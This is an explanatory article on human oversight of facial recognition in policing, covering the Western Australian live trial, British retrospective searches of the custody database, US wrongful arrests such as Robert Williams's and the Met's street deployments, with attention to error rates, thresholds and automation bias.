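# Human oversight of automated decisions in policing, content moderation and public surveillance

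## How a machine's judgement and a person's check fit together

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person supervises software that flags, scores or decides cases, and can step in when it gets one wrong. Police forces use such software to identify people from their faces and to estimate how dangerous a suspect may be. Social media companies use it to find and remove posts, and other authorities use it to issue fines. When critics point out that the software can make mistakes, its operators usually reply that a person checks the result. That check can be a strong safeguard or almost none, depending on what the person sees and can change.

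### From a camera to a conversation

Between June and October 2026, the Western Australia Police Force trialled live facial recognition, in which cameras film a crowd and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. Bunch, in *AI-assisted face-scanning tech nabbing wanted people*, reported three arrests during a single media event to promote the technology. Each arrest should have followed the steps set out in *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the force's public page on the trial.

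A camera on or near a marked van picks up a face. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features, and compares it with the templates of the photographs on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The police set a threshold for this score beforehand, and if no score reaches it, the software blurs the face on the operator's screen and deletes the data. If a score does reach it, the system raises an alert, which a person then checks.

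An officer compares the two pictures, looks at the score and considers factors such as the conditions at the camera. In Britain, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) splits this work between an operator, who assesses the alert and passes it on, and an engagement officer, who makes the final decision about approaching the person. The Western Australian force, which modelled its trial on British practice, also has operators and engagement officers. The officer then asks the person who they are. The force's rules don't allow an arrest based on an alert alone, so the officer has to confirm the match first.

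### Who decides what

Automation is assistive when the software's output informs a person who makes the decision, and substitutive when the output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Many systems fall between the two.

At the assistive end, a person decides every case. British police are supposed to work this way when they use retrospective facial recognition, which means searching custody photographs for the face of an unknown person in a CCTV still. According to the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator assesses the faces that the search returns, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. In other systems, a person decides only the cases that the software flags, as in the Western Australian trial. In a third kind, the software acts first and a person hears any appeal. Meta, the owner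 of Facebook and Instagram, is handing more of its moderation to AI while keeping people for account appeals, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

At the substitutive end, people supervise only the system as a whole. They test it, watch its error rates and can switch it off. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a computer decides better or faster than its operator can follow, the operator can judge only in a general way whether its decisions look acceptable, which she thought an impossible task. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, discusses this argument. In a later checklist (2026), the EDPS asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, with stricter and more formal checks where a mistake could seriously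 harm someone's rights.

One system can sit at several points of the range at once. In Western Australia, officers dealt with 292 alerts, while the software alone decided to let the other 1.38 million faces pass, with immediate effect. The officers were therefore checking for false matches but not for matches the software had missed, although few people would object to being let through.

### False alerts, misses and the threshold

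A false positive is a case the system flags wrongly, such as a passer-by wrongly matched to a wanted man. A false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't. Raising the similarity threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures the trade-off between finding people and raising false alerts for one product. The Western Australian system is a different product, from the Japanese company NEC. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used footage from 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, mostly about ten times each. It ran the footage against a watchlist of roughly 180,000 custody photographs. It added the volunteers' own pictures to the list to measure how often the software found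 them, and left those pictures out to measure false alerts, since any match was then wrong.

| Threshold | Sought people found | Sought people missed | False alerts in about 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminates every false alert but misses about eleven more sought people in every hundred. That seems a good trade-off under the test's favourable conditions. The volunteers' watchlist pictures were taken on the same day as the footage, and the weather was bright. A real watchlist will contain older and worse photographs, so a strict threshold would probably miss more people.

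A longer watchlist also raises the risk of false alerts, since every extra photograph is another chance of a wrong match. The National Physical Laboratory expects the false alert rate to rise in proportion to the number of photographs. At threshold 55, it would go from about one passer-by in 57,000 with 1,800 photographs on the list to about one in 5,700 with 18,000.

False alerts affect some groups more than others. At threshold 45, the software wrongly matched Black women on 5% of their passes and white women on none. At 55, the laboratory counts the system as equitable because the remaining differences are not statistically significant. That conclusion is based on seven false alerts involving three people, which the laboratory concedes are too few to reveal a difference between groups. The test does show that a stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer people of any group.

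British police have tried a stricter threshold for retrospective searches of the national custody database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs ordered the change after learning in September 2024 that the search more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The higher threshold reduced the bias considerably, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. Some of the lost leads must have pointed to the wrong person, but the reported figures don't show how many.

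Whoever sets the threshold also decides, before a deployment starts, how many false alerts the officers at the van will have to catch. The College of Policing warns forces against aiming for the highest possible detection rate, because false alerts may become too many to manage, and suggests keeping them below one per 1,000 passers-by in most deployments.

### What the Western Australian figures measure

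The Western Australia Police Force gives these final totals for its 100 deployments: 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect, and 122 arrests. It puts the error rate at 0.00065%. That is nine divided by the number of faces. Nine divided by the number of alerts is a rather different figure:

- 9 ÷ 1,380,882 = 0.00065% of faces, or about one in 153,000
- 9 ÷ 292 = 3.1% of alerts, or about one in 32

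Both are correct. The first matters to a passer-by who is not on the watchlist and wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged on a walk through town, and the second matters to the officer who must decide how much to trust an alert and to the person the officer is about to approach.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* discusses an earlier count of over 905,000 faces and 209 alerts, 8 of them incorrect. Those errors amounted to 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. The next 83 alerts included only one more error, which lowered the share of incorrect alerts to 3.1%. With so few errors, the percentage fluctuates easily, so the difference between 3.8% and 3.1% is weak evidence of a real change.

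The share of alerts that are false depends on how many sought people are in the crowd, as well as on the software. If the cameras had made the same nine mistakes in a crowd with a tenth as many sought people, there would have been about 28 correct alerts instead of 283, and about a quarter of all alerts would have been false. The share was much higher at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where South Wales Police used an older NEC system with half a million custody images. ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate* gives 173 correct alerts and 2,297 false ones, so 93% were false. The police blamed poor photographs from other agencies and an old algorithm, among other things.

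The Western Australian totals don't count the people on the watchlist whom the system failed to flag. The College of Policing explains that a force can measure these misses only by adding people it knows to the watchlist and placing them in the crowd. So when the Western Australian force calls its results a sign of high accuracy, it is referring only to false alerts.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia would calculate the error rate from the number of people arrested. In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, he argues that the true rate will emerge only when the courts have heard the cases of all 122. If half escape conviction, he says, the rate is 50%. This confuses acquittal with misidentification, since a court may acquit someone the camera identified correctly. His objection to using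 the total number of faces is stronger, because almost any system looks accurate when its operator divides the errors by everyone who walked past.

Police commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest, and that each ended in a conversation and some questions. So the check on the street worked in all nine cases, but the earlier check on the screen did not spare any of these people from being approached. In London, ten people set off false alerts in a year, and police did not stop four of them, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

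### When the check is only nominal

The British factsheet says that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers always decide what to do with a match. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) likewise promises no automated decisions or enforcement. These statements accurately describe who formally decides, but the EDPS considers it a mistake to infer from this that the process isn't automated. If a reviewer accepts the output mainly because the machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system, the EDPS wants its operator to treat it as fully automated.

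Lack of time is the simplest way for a check to become a formality. The EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to assess each item. Live facial recognition is rushed by design, because officers must act before the person walks too far away. At a 2018 trial in Stratford, east London, Hannah Couchman of the campaign group Liberty watched from the operations room. The police had assured Liberty that an officer would compare the faces before anyone intervened. According to The Inquirer's *Brit cops admit facial recognition trial resulted in, er, zero arrests*, Couchman told reporters that a description of a man went out over the radio immediately, and that two officers had already taken him aside when Couchman reached the spot. This is an opponent's account of one alert eight years ago, but it shows how easily officers can skip the comparison.

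A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack independent information. The op-ed in Eurasia Review points out that looking again at the same two photographs adds no new evidence. In Western Australia, the officer also considers the similarity score that triggered the alert, so the same number counts again in the check. With live recognition, the person is present and can give a name, which provides independent information. This check is easy and effective, but it burdens innocent passers-by.

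After a retrospective facial recognition search, officers may have nobody to question about the match until they make an arrest. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* summarises a Washington Post investigation of American police departments. A match should only supply a lead, but of the 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to judge, 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

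Reviewers also need the authority to change a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could reject or change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy caseloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, real freedom to act and the intention to prevent harm.

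Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence speaks against it. An officer who believes an alert from a system that is right 31 times in 32 is being sensible. The officer shows automation bias by still believing the alert when the man stopped is plainly twenty years too old to be the person sought. The bias also differs from obedience, since a Polish adviser ordered not to override the system may have seen its error perfectly well. Experiments have produced the bias in doctors, among others, and there is also evidence from police work. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, draws on data from the two major British police trials. According to Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*, officers in one trial judged between 33% and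 100% of matches credible, depending on the deployment, while the share that proved correct never rose above 44%. High scores made officers more likely to believe a match. The researchers also saw some officers start to discount alerts after a false one, so people can become less deferential.

### Why authorities automate, and what critics object to

The most obvious reason to automate these judgements is volume. No team of officers could compare 1.38 million faces with a watchlist from memory, and British forces run more than 25,000 searches of the national custody database each month. Speed and cost are the next reasons. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites a government estimate that AI will free six million police hours a year. Software also applies the same threshold to the last face of the day as to the first, although it repeats its mistakes just as consistently.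 In content moderation, automation can also spare people distressing work. Moderators spend their days on graphic violence and child abuse material, often without psychological support. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* quotes a statement in which Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to machines.

Critics object to the errors and to who is affected by them. The BBC reports that eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged were black. Ten is a small sample, and the make-up of the watchlist can affect who gets a false alert, but the pattern is consistent with the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

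Accountability is another worry. The EDPS warns against putting a person into the process merely to deflect blame for the system's decisions. According to Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*, police in Western Australia published their impact assessments and a register of deployments, but they are evaluating their own facial recognition trial. The state's information commissioner said the police had not invited the office to any formal consultation.

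The last objection is to the surveillance itself. Biometric Update calculates that the trial scanned a number of faces equal to about 45% of the state's population, though this presumably includes repeat scans of the same people. Nobody who walks through the camera's zone can opt out. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre, quoted by Infobae, doubts that scanning more than a million people is proportionate in a democracy. Checking the alerts better would not meet that objection, because the scan happens before any officer looks at the screen.

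## Arrests after facial recognition searches

Police in Britain and the United States have used retrospective facial recognition searches to arrest people for crimes committed a hundred miles or more away, some of them in places the suspect had never visited. Mistakes ought to be easier to catch in these searches than with live cameras, which give an officer a few seconds to decide about the person in front of them. In a retrospective search, police have a picture of an unknown face and usually plenty of time, and several people can check the result before anyone makes an arrest.

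### From a picture to an arrest

The picture may come from a CCTV camera, a phone, a doorbell, a dashcam or social media. In England and Wales, the investigator sends it to a trained operator, who runs it against the Police National Database, where forces share about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar photographs, known as candidates. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the database's algorithm, such a search has two settings: the number of candidates it returns and the similarity threshold. Without a threshold, the software always returns the people who look most like the culprit, even if the police have never photographed him and so none of them committed the crime.

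The operator passes any match to the investigating officer, who compares the pictures again. Under the procedure in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's results, the officer must then look for other evidence before acting. The match counts as intelligence, not evidence. A fingerprint or a phone that was near the scene might corroborate it. English law then allows an arrest without a warrant if the officer has reasonable grounds for suspicion and the arrest is necessary. American police follow similar steps, but they often also show a witness a set of photographs, and a detective usually asks a judge for a warrant.

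Three or four people are supposed to check the software's result, but the operator and the investigator compare the same two pictures, and a judge relies on the detective's written account. Only a search for other evidence can show that two closely matching faces belong to different people.

### Three wrongful arrests

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States after a facial recognition match. Someone had stolen watches from a Shinola shop in the city in October 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through their facial recognition system, which matched it to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Their report warned that the match was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detroit police then put the photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security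 contractor, who chose Williams. The contractor had watched the video but had not seen the theft. Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview, he held the still next to his face to show that he was a different man.

The report carried a clear warning, but the police treated the contractor's choice in the line-up as the evidence they still needed. The contractor had seen the thief only in the video, so the line-up was just another comparison between the video and the licence photograph.

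Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail because of a similar mistake, a month in North Carolina and another 50 days in Jacksonville, Florida. According to Atlanta Black Star, the case concerned a stolen car that someone bought in a Jacksonville supermarket car park on 2 April 2025. Richardson lives 400 miles away and says he had never been to Florida. He told Action News Jax that the misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job. The State Attorney's Office later told the station that an 85% facial recognition match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough for probable cause, the American standard for an arrest.

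The 85% similarity score measures how alike two pictures are on one algorithm's own scale, not the probability that they show the same person. Futurism reports that in an earlier Jacksonville case the software had produced a "93 percent match" for Robert Dillon, who was also innocent. How much the two eyewitnesses add to the evidence depends on whether the police showed them a photograph that the software had chosen. Richardson says investigators never contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida, a check that would not have relied on his face.

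The British case reveals the most about the human check, because nobody disputes that one took place. On 8 January 2026, Hampshire officers handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police wanted him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a hundred miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The officers took him into custody anyway and held him for almost ten hours.

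Choudhury wears a beard, while the suspect in the footage had no facial hair and, according to Choudhury, looked about 18. Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful and says it was based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment after the match. Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), lists other warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested Because of Police Errors*. Choudhury had no convictions, and his custody photograph was more than four years old. The police had it only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. This is one side's account in a dispute over damages, but the police could easily have checked the distance and the age of the photograph.

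Choudhury says that when other Thames Valley officers arrived to interview him, they told him they had looked at the footage and his picture and already knew he was not the suspect. If his account is correct, officers of the same force compared the same two faces and reached opposite conclusions, so it was possible for a person to tell the two men apart. The investigating officers may have looked for similarities because the software had just suggested him, but their reasoning is not public. The arresting officers were acting for another force and seem to have left that force to deal with his alibi.

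### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a match

Robert Dillon's case shows how a line-up can make a false match look stronger. In August 2024 police arrested Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, over an attempt to lure a child in a fast-food restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from his home. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, gives his side of the case. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photographs through facial recognition software, and a restaurant worker picked Dillon from a photo line-up. The police obtained a warrant on that basis. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says the false match tainted the line-up.

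In an ordinary line-up, the police already suspect someone for a reason unrelated to the person's face, such as a fingerprint. They mix the suspect's photograph with those of other people who fit the witness's description. If the witness picks the suspect, the police have two separate pieces of evidence. After a facial recognition match, the suspect is in the line-up because they look like the culprit, while the others only fit a general description. A witness who picks the most similar face will therefore tend to pick the suspect, even if the suspect is innocent.

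Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time and, in a fair line-up, picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six (60 ÷ 10). If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the same pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2 (60 ÷ 50). The identification is then almost no evidence of guilt, even though the witness is just as sincere and sounds just as certain to a jury.

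A US federal court accepted this reasoning in August 2025, in a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, another Detroit resident whom police had wrongly arrested. The court found that putting a false match in a line-up is "likely to cause the false match to be selected" (quoted in ACLU, 2026).

The same problem affects confirmation by people who aren't eyewitnesses. Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer whether Sawyer was the man in a picture, and the officer said yes but later retracted the identification. A detective in Fargo, North Dakota, compared the photographs himself and sought out Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. Knowing Sawyer personally should have helped the probation officer, but all these people were judging resemblance after software had already picked out the suspects because they resembled the person in the image.

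### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams sued Detroit, and the June 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone solely because of a facial recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. Before showing a witness a photograph of someone the software suggested, police need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Officers must take training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the terms for four years.

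The department ran 100 searches in 2023 and 9 in 2025. The new rules probably explain part of the fall, since a detective who needs other evidence anyway has less reason to ask for a search. However, the police chief had already announced stricter rules for line-ups in August 2023, after Woodruff's lawsuit became public. The search counts also don't show whether Detroit now solves fewer crimes or whether its detectives handle the remaining matches better.

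I find the rule on line-ups more useful than a general warning that a match is "only a lead".

The Michigan State Police gave that same warning before Williams's arrest, but the new rule specifies what a detective must find before going to a witness.

### How often this happens

A January 2025 Washington Post investigation found that 15 of 23 police departments had made arrests after facial recognition searches without independent evidence. The departments weren't a random sample, so this isn't a national rate, but it shows that the practice goes well beyond one or two careless forces. The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people before arresting them by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up DNA and fingerprints.

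The number of known cases has roughly doubled since then. In April 2026 the ACLU cited more than a dozen in addition to the case of its client Kimberlee Williams, and a local news report puts its count at 15 or more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counts Richardson's case as the 14th. These figures are a minimum, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that the police used the software.

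Police may not be told that a suspect's name came from facial recognition, as happened in Kimberlee Williams's case. In 2020 a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had suggested Williams as the suspect in a fraud. Ten days later, the investigator wrote to a detective in another county only that "the impostor was recognized as" Williams. The detective copied those words into the police report, compared the photographs and sought a warrant. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail in 2021. The ACLU wrote its letter about the case almost five years later.

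Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Choudhury, too, learned about the software only after he had complained. Wilding and Boffey found in police chiefs' documents that, as of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. In a December 2025 statement, the association of the commissioners who oversee police forces attributed the lack of known harm to luck (APCC, 2025). Police arrested Choudhury five weeks later. That same month, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had held for 13 hours after a facial recognition match.

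A count of wrongful arrests cannot give an error rate either. Calculating one requires the number of arrests that followed a search and how many of those were of the wrong person, and neither country publishes these figures.

### The test of the national database's algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the software itself returns the wrong person. It tested the version that British police use, made by the German company Cognitec, with about 180,000 custody photographs and pictures of the 401 volunteers from its live recognition test. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, where any face returned was wrong.

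| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

When the person was in the database and no threshold was set, the software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person is absent, the software can return a wrong face, and how often it does so varies widely between demographic groups. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, rising to 9.9% for Black women. The rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29, and Choudhury belongs to both groups.

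The laboratory also estimated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests but 27% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong top candidates. The actual shares will differ because the test database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers from each group. Only people with a photograph in the database are at risk, and some, like Choudhury, may be there because of an earlier mistake.

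Real searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while a burglar on CCTV may be blurred or half turned away. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test's, and the risk of a wrong match grows with its size. The laboratory tested only the software, not the officers who check its suggestions.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that newer Cognitec versions perform better, so the results don't apply to facial recognition in general. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm and says it can run without significant differences between groups.

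Meanwhile, police chiefs had to choose a threshold for the old software. They raised it, then lowered it after forces complained of losing leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* dates both changes to November 2024, slightly closer together than Wilding and Boffey do. The Home Office and the police chiefs refuse to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

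The chiefs kept the more lenient setting, which made the human check more important. They reissued training and guidance to remind users that an operator and an investigator must assess every possible match.

### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined how well those checks work. Its inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published their findings in November. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that some didn't know that a result was intelligence, not evidence. Inspectors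 found that in a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the software and taken inappropriate action.

Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so the heaviest users of the results tended to understand them least. Most existing training is for the operators who run searches, although investigators decide whether to make an arrest.

In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, nearly two thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users took part in the survey, so the results may not reflect what the rest know.

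Audits could reveal such mistakes, but 31 of the 43 forces in England and Wales could not show that they had audited the required 1% of their facial recognition records. Two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Of the other 31, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent in incomplete information or none.

Poor records also prevented the inspectors from determining with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, objects that someone could become a suspect without any record of why. It accepts that these searches may have a place under limits like those for DNA and fingerprints.

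The inspectors made 16 recommendations. By mid-2027, every force should have its own policy, and the national training for investigators should cover facial recognition. By the end of that year, there should be independent oversight, better data on results and mandatory training for users of a new national system. The inspectors also asked the Home Office to consider legislation, which the government has already promised. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads the police chiefs' work on the database, replied that work on these points was under way and that investigators must make further checks before acting on a match.

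### The case for the searches

Police value these searches mainly for their speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. Police arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours, with the help of CCTV images and facial recognition, after he attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. He received a life sentence in 2021. A later edition of the factsheet describes a group of men who forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home, where one of them assaulted her. Police had a name within ten minutes and made an arrest within a day, which allowed them to protect the victim. Another man admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him.

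The searches can also help with large investigations. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* credits them with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. The inspectors found that forces now have less need to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals, which can protect privacy. The searches can also identify missing or dead people.

These are real benefits, and a rule that prevented every false lead would sacrifice some of them. But the police can't yet show how often the searches help. Forces in England and Wales make more than 300,000 requests a year, but the inspectors found that they generally couldn't demonstrate that the searches had improved their performance. The same inspectorate had earlier urged forces to make fuller use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Scotland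 has clearer figures, with 81 leads from 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or about 2%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025). Searches are cheap, so that may still be worthwhile, but the rate is much lower than the successful examples suggest.

The other main defence is that officers decide whom to arrest. The Home Office says that no decision rests solely on a possible match, and Thames Valley Police says its officers made their own assessment of Choudhury. Formally, that makes the search assistive. But the officers had no known reason to look at Choudhury until the software returned him as a possible match, and they then assessed him by judging the same resemblance. In a letter to Choudhury, the force conceded that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer also told him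 there was no need to raise the matter as a wider lesson for the organisation, because the use of facial recognition was already under review.

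## Face recognition on the street in London and in US immigration stops

When officers use facial recognition on the street, rather than to search stored photographs, they can question the person before deciding on an arrest. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and US immigration officers both use it this way, but they seem to treat the result very differently. For the Met, an alert is a reason to speak to someone, while US immigration officials have said, according to a senior congressman, that a match on an officer's phone can outweigh a birth certificate.

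### From the watchlist to the stop

A London deployment begins with a watchlist, which the Met compiles mainly from custody photographs. By October 2026 a typical list held about 18,500 people. The force's policy of September 2024 allows live facial recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will turn up. According to the media law blog Inforrm, the force finds crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top quarter for their part of the city count as hotspots, and officers also draw on what the policy calls operational experience. For these deployments, the watchlist may include only people in five categories, based on types of offence or on court orders. Someone senior must authorise each deployment after assessing whether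 it is proportionate.

The cameras then film the street, and the software alerts an officer in a control van when a face scores high enough against a photograph on the list. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records every deployment from 6 January to 16 October and lists a minimum score of 0.64 for each. That score is on the scale of the force's NEC software, so it can't be compared with the thresholds of 45 to 63 in the laboratory test of Corsight's product.

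The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, a Reuters report from May 2026, describes a deployment in Victoria, central London. Within an hour, the system had sent the police van a possible match. Officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Half an hour later, a second alert led officers to handcuff another man.

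The officer has to decide more than whether two faces match. Some people are on the list because a court has limited what they may do, and when the camera picks them out they may be obeying every condition or breaking one. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition, told Reuters about a convicted paedophile whom the cameras identified as he walked holding an eight-year-old girl's hand. He is now back in prison. The software identified him, but an officer had to recognise that the child's presence was significant.

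### What researchers saw in the control room

The best independent evidence on how London officers handle alerts is now seven years old. The Met held ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, and Fussey and Murray (2019) describe the last six in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. Researchers watched all six from beginning to end. They sat with officers in the control rooms, talked to the teams on the street and attended the briefings.

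The system produced 46 matches, of which the researchers could analyse 42. Operators rejected 16 because they did not believe the two pictures showed the same person. They judged the other 26 credible enough for a stop, but officers lost four of those people in the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and asked them to identify themselves. Fourteen were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

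News reports said the system was wrong four times out of five. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, gives the figure as 81%, which counts as wrong the 34 of 42 matches that were not confirmed as correct. But nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose matches the operators rejected or the four who disappeared, so some of those matches may have been correct. The firmer figure is 14 wrong stops out of 22, or 64%, which is still high.

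Even if all 16 rejections were right, the operators let at least 14 wrong matches through, so they stopped at most slightly more than half of the software's errors. If some of the rejected matches were correct, they stopped a smaller share.

Fussey and Murray report that operators judged matches inconsistently and that there was a "presumption to intervene". Officers leaned towards stopping the person the system had picked out, although the purpose of the check was to decide whether they should. This could happen because the officers have come out to find wanted people and have only a minute or so to act on an alert before the person is gone. For them, a mistaken stop means only a short conversation, while wrongly dismissing an alert could let a violent suspect get away.

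Comparing faces could not reveal some errors. The Met had to assemble its watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. The software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for lesser matters. The software had identified those people correctly, but the lesser offences would probably not have put them on the list.

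The Met attacked the findings when they came out, although it had earlier declined an opportunity to reply to a draft.

### The figures for 2026

The technology has improved a great deal since then. The Met's record for 2026 covers 295 deployments, with about 4.6 million faces scanned, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests. The force confirmed 17 of the alerts as false. These totals are approximate because a few rows of the record don't add up. That is about one false alert in 170, compared with one in 32 in Western Australia. The Met lists roughly 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of these were wrong, about one alert in 44 would have been false, which is still far better than in the trials.

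More than a third of the alerts, around 1,050, led to no action. Nearly all of them were correct matches, so mistaken identity can explain only a small part of this. Some of these people were probably like the first man in Victoria, on the list but doing nothing wrong. Officers evidently don't arrest someone just because the match is correct, and human judgement seems to make a large difference to the outcome.

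It is harder to tell whether the operators catch the software's mistakes. With so few false alerts, an operator who approved every match without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. The low number of errors is therefore due to the software and its threshold, and would be much the same whether the human check was excellent or worthless. The Met could test the operators by adding deliberately wrong matches to the alerts and counting how many they reject.

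The record doesn't include ethnicity, so the latest breakdown by ethnicity comes from the annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. Deployments led to 962 arrests in that period, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged that year were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant, the BBC reported.

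The result is informative even with only ten cases. If 40% of the people who walked past the cameras had been black, which is far above their share of London's population, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance only about once in 80 times. This does not prove that the software is biased, since the make-up of the watchlist could also be the reason. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a better algorithm would not correct an unbalanced list.

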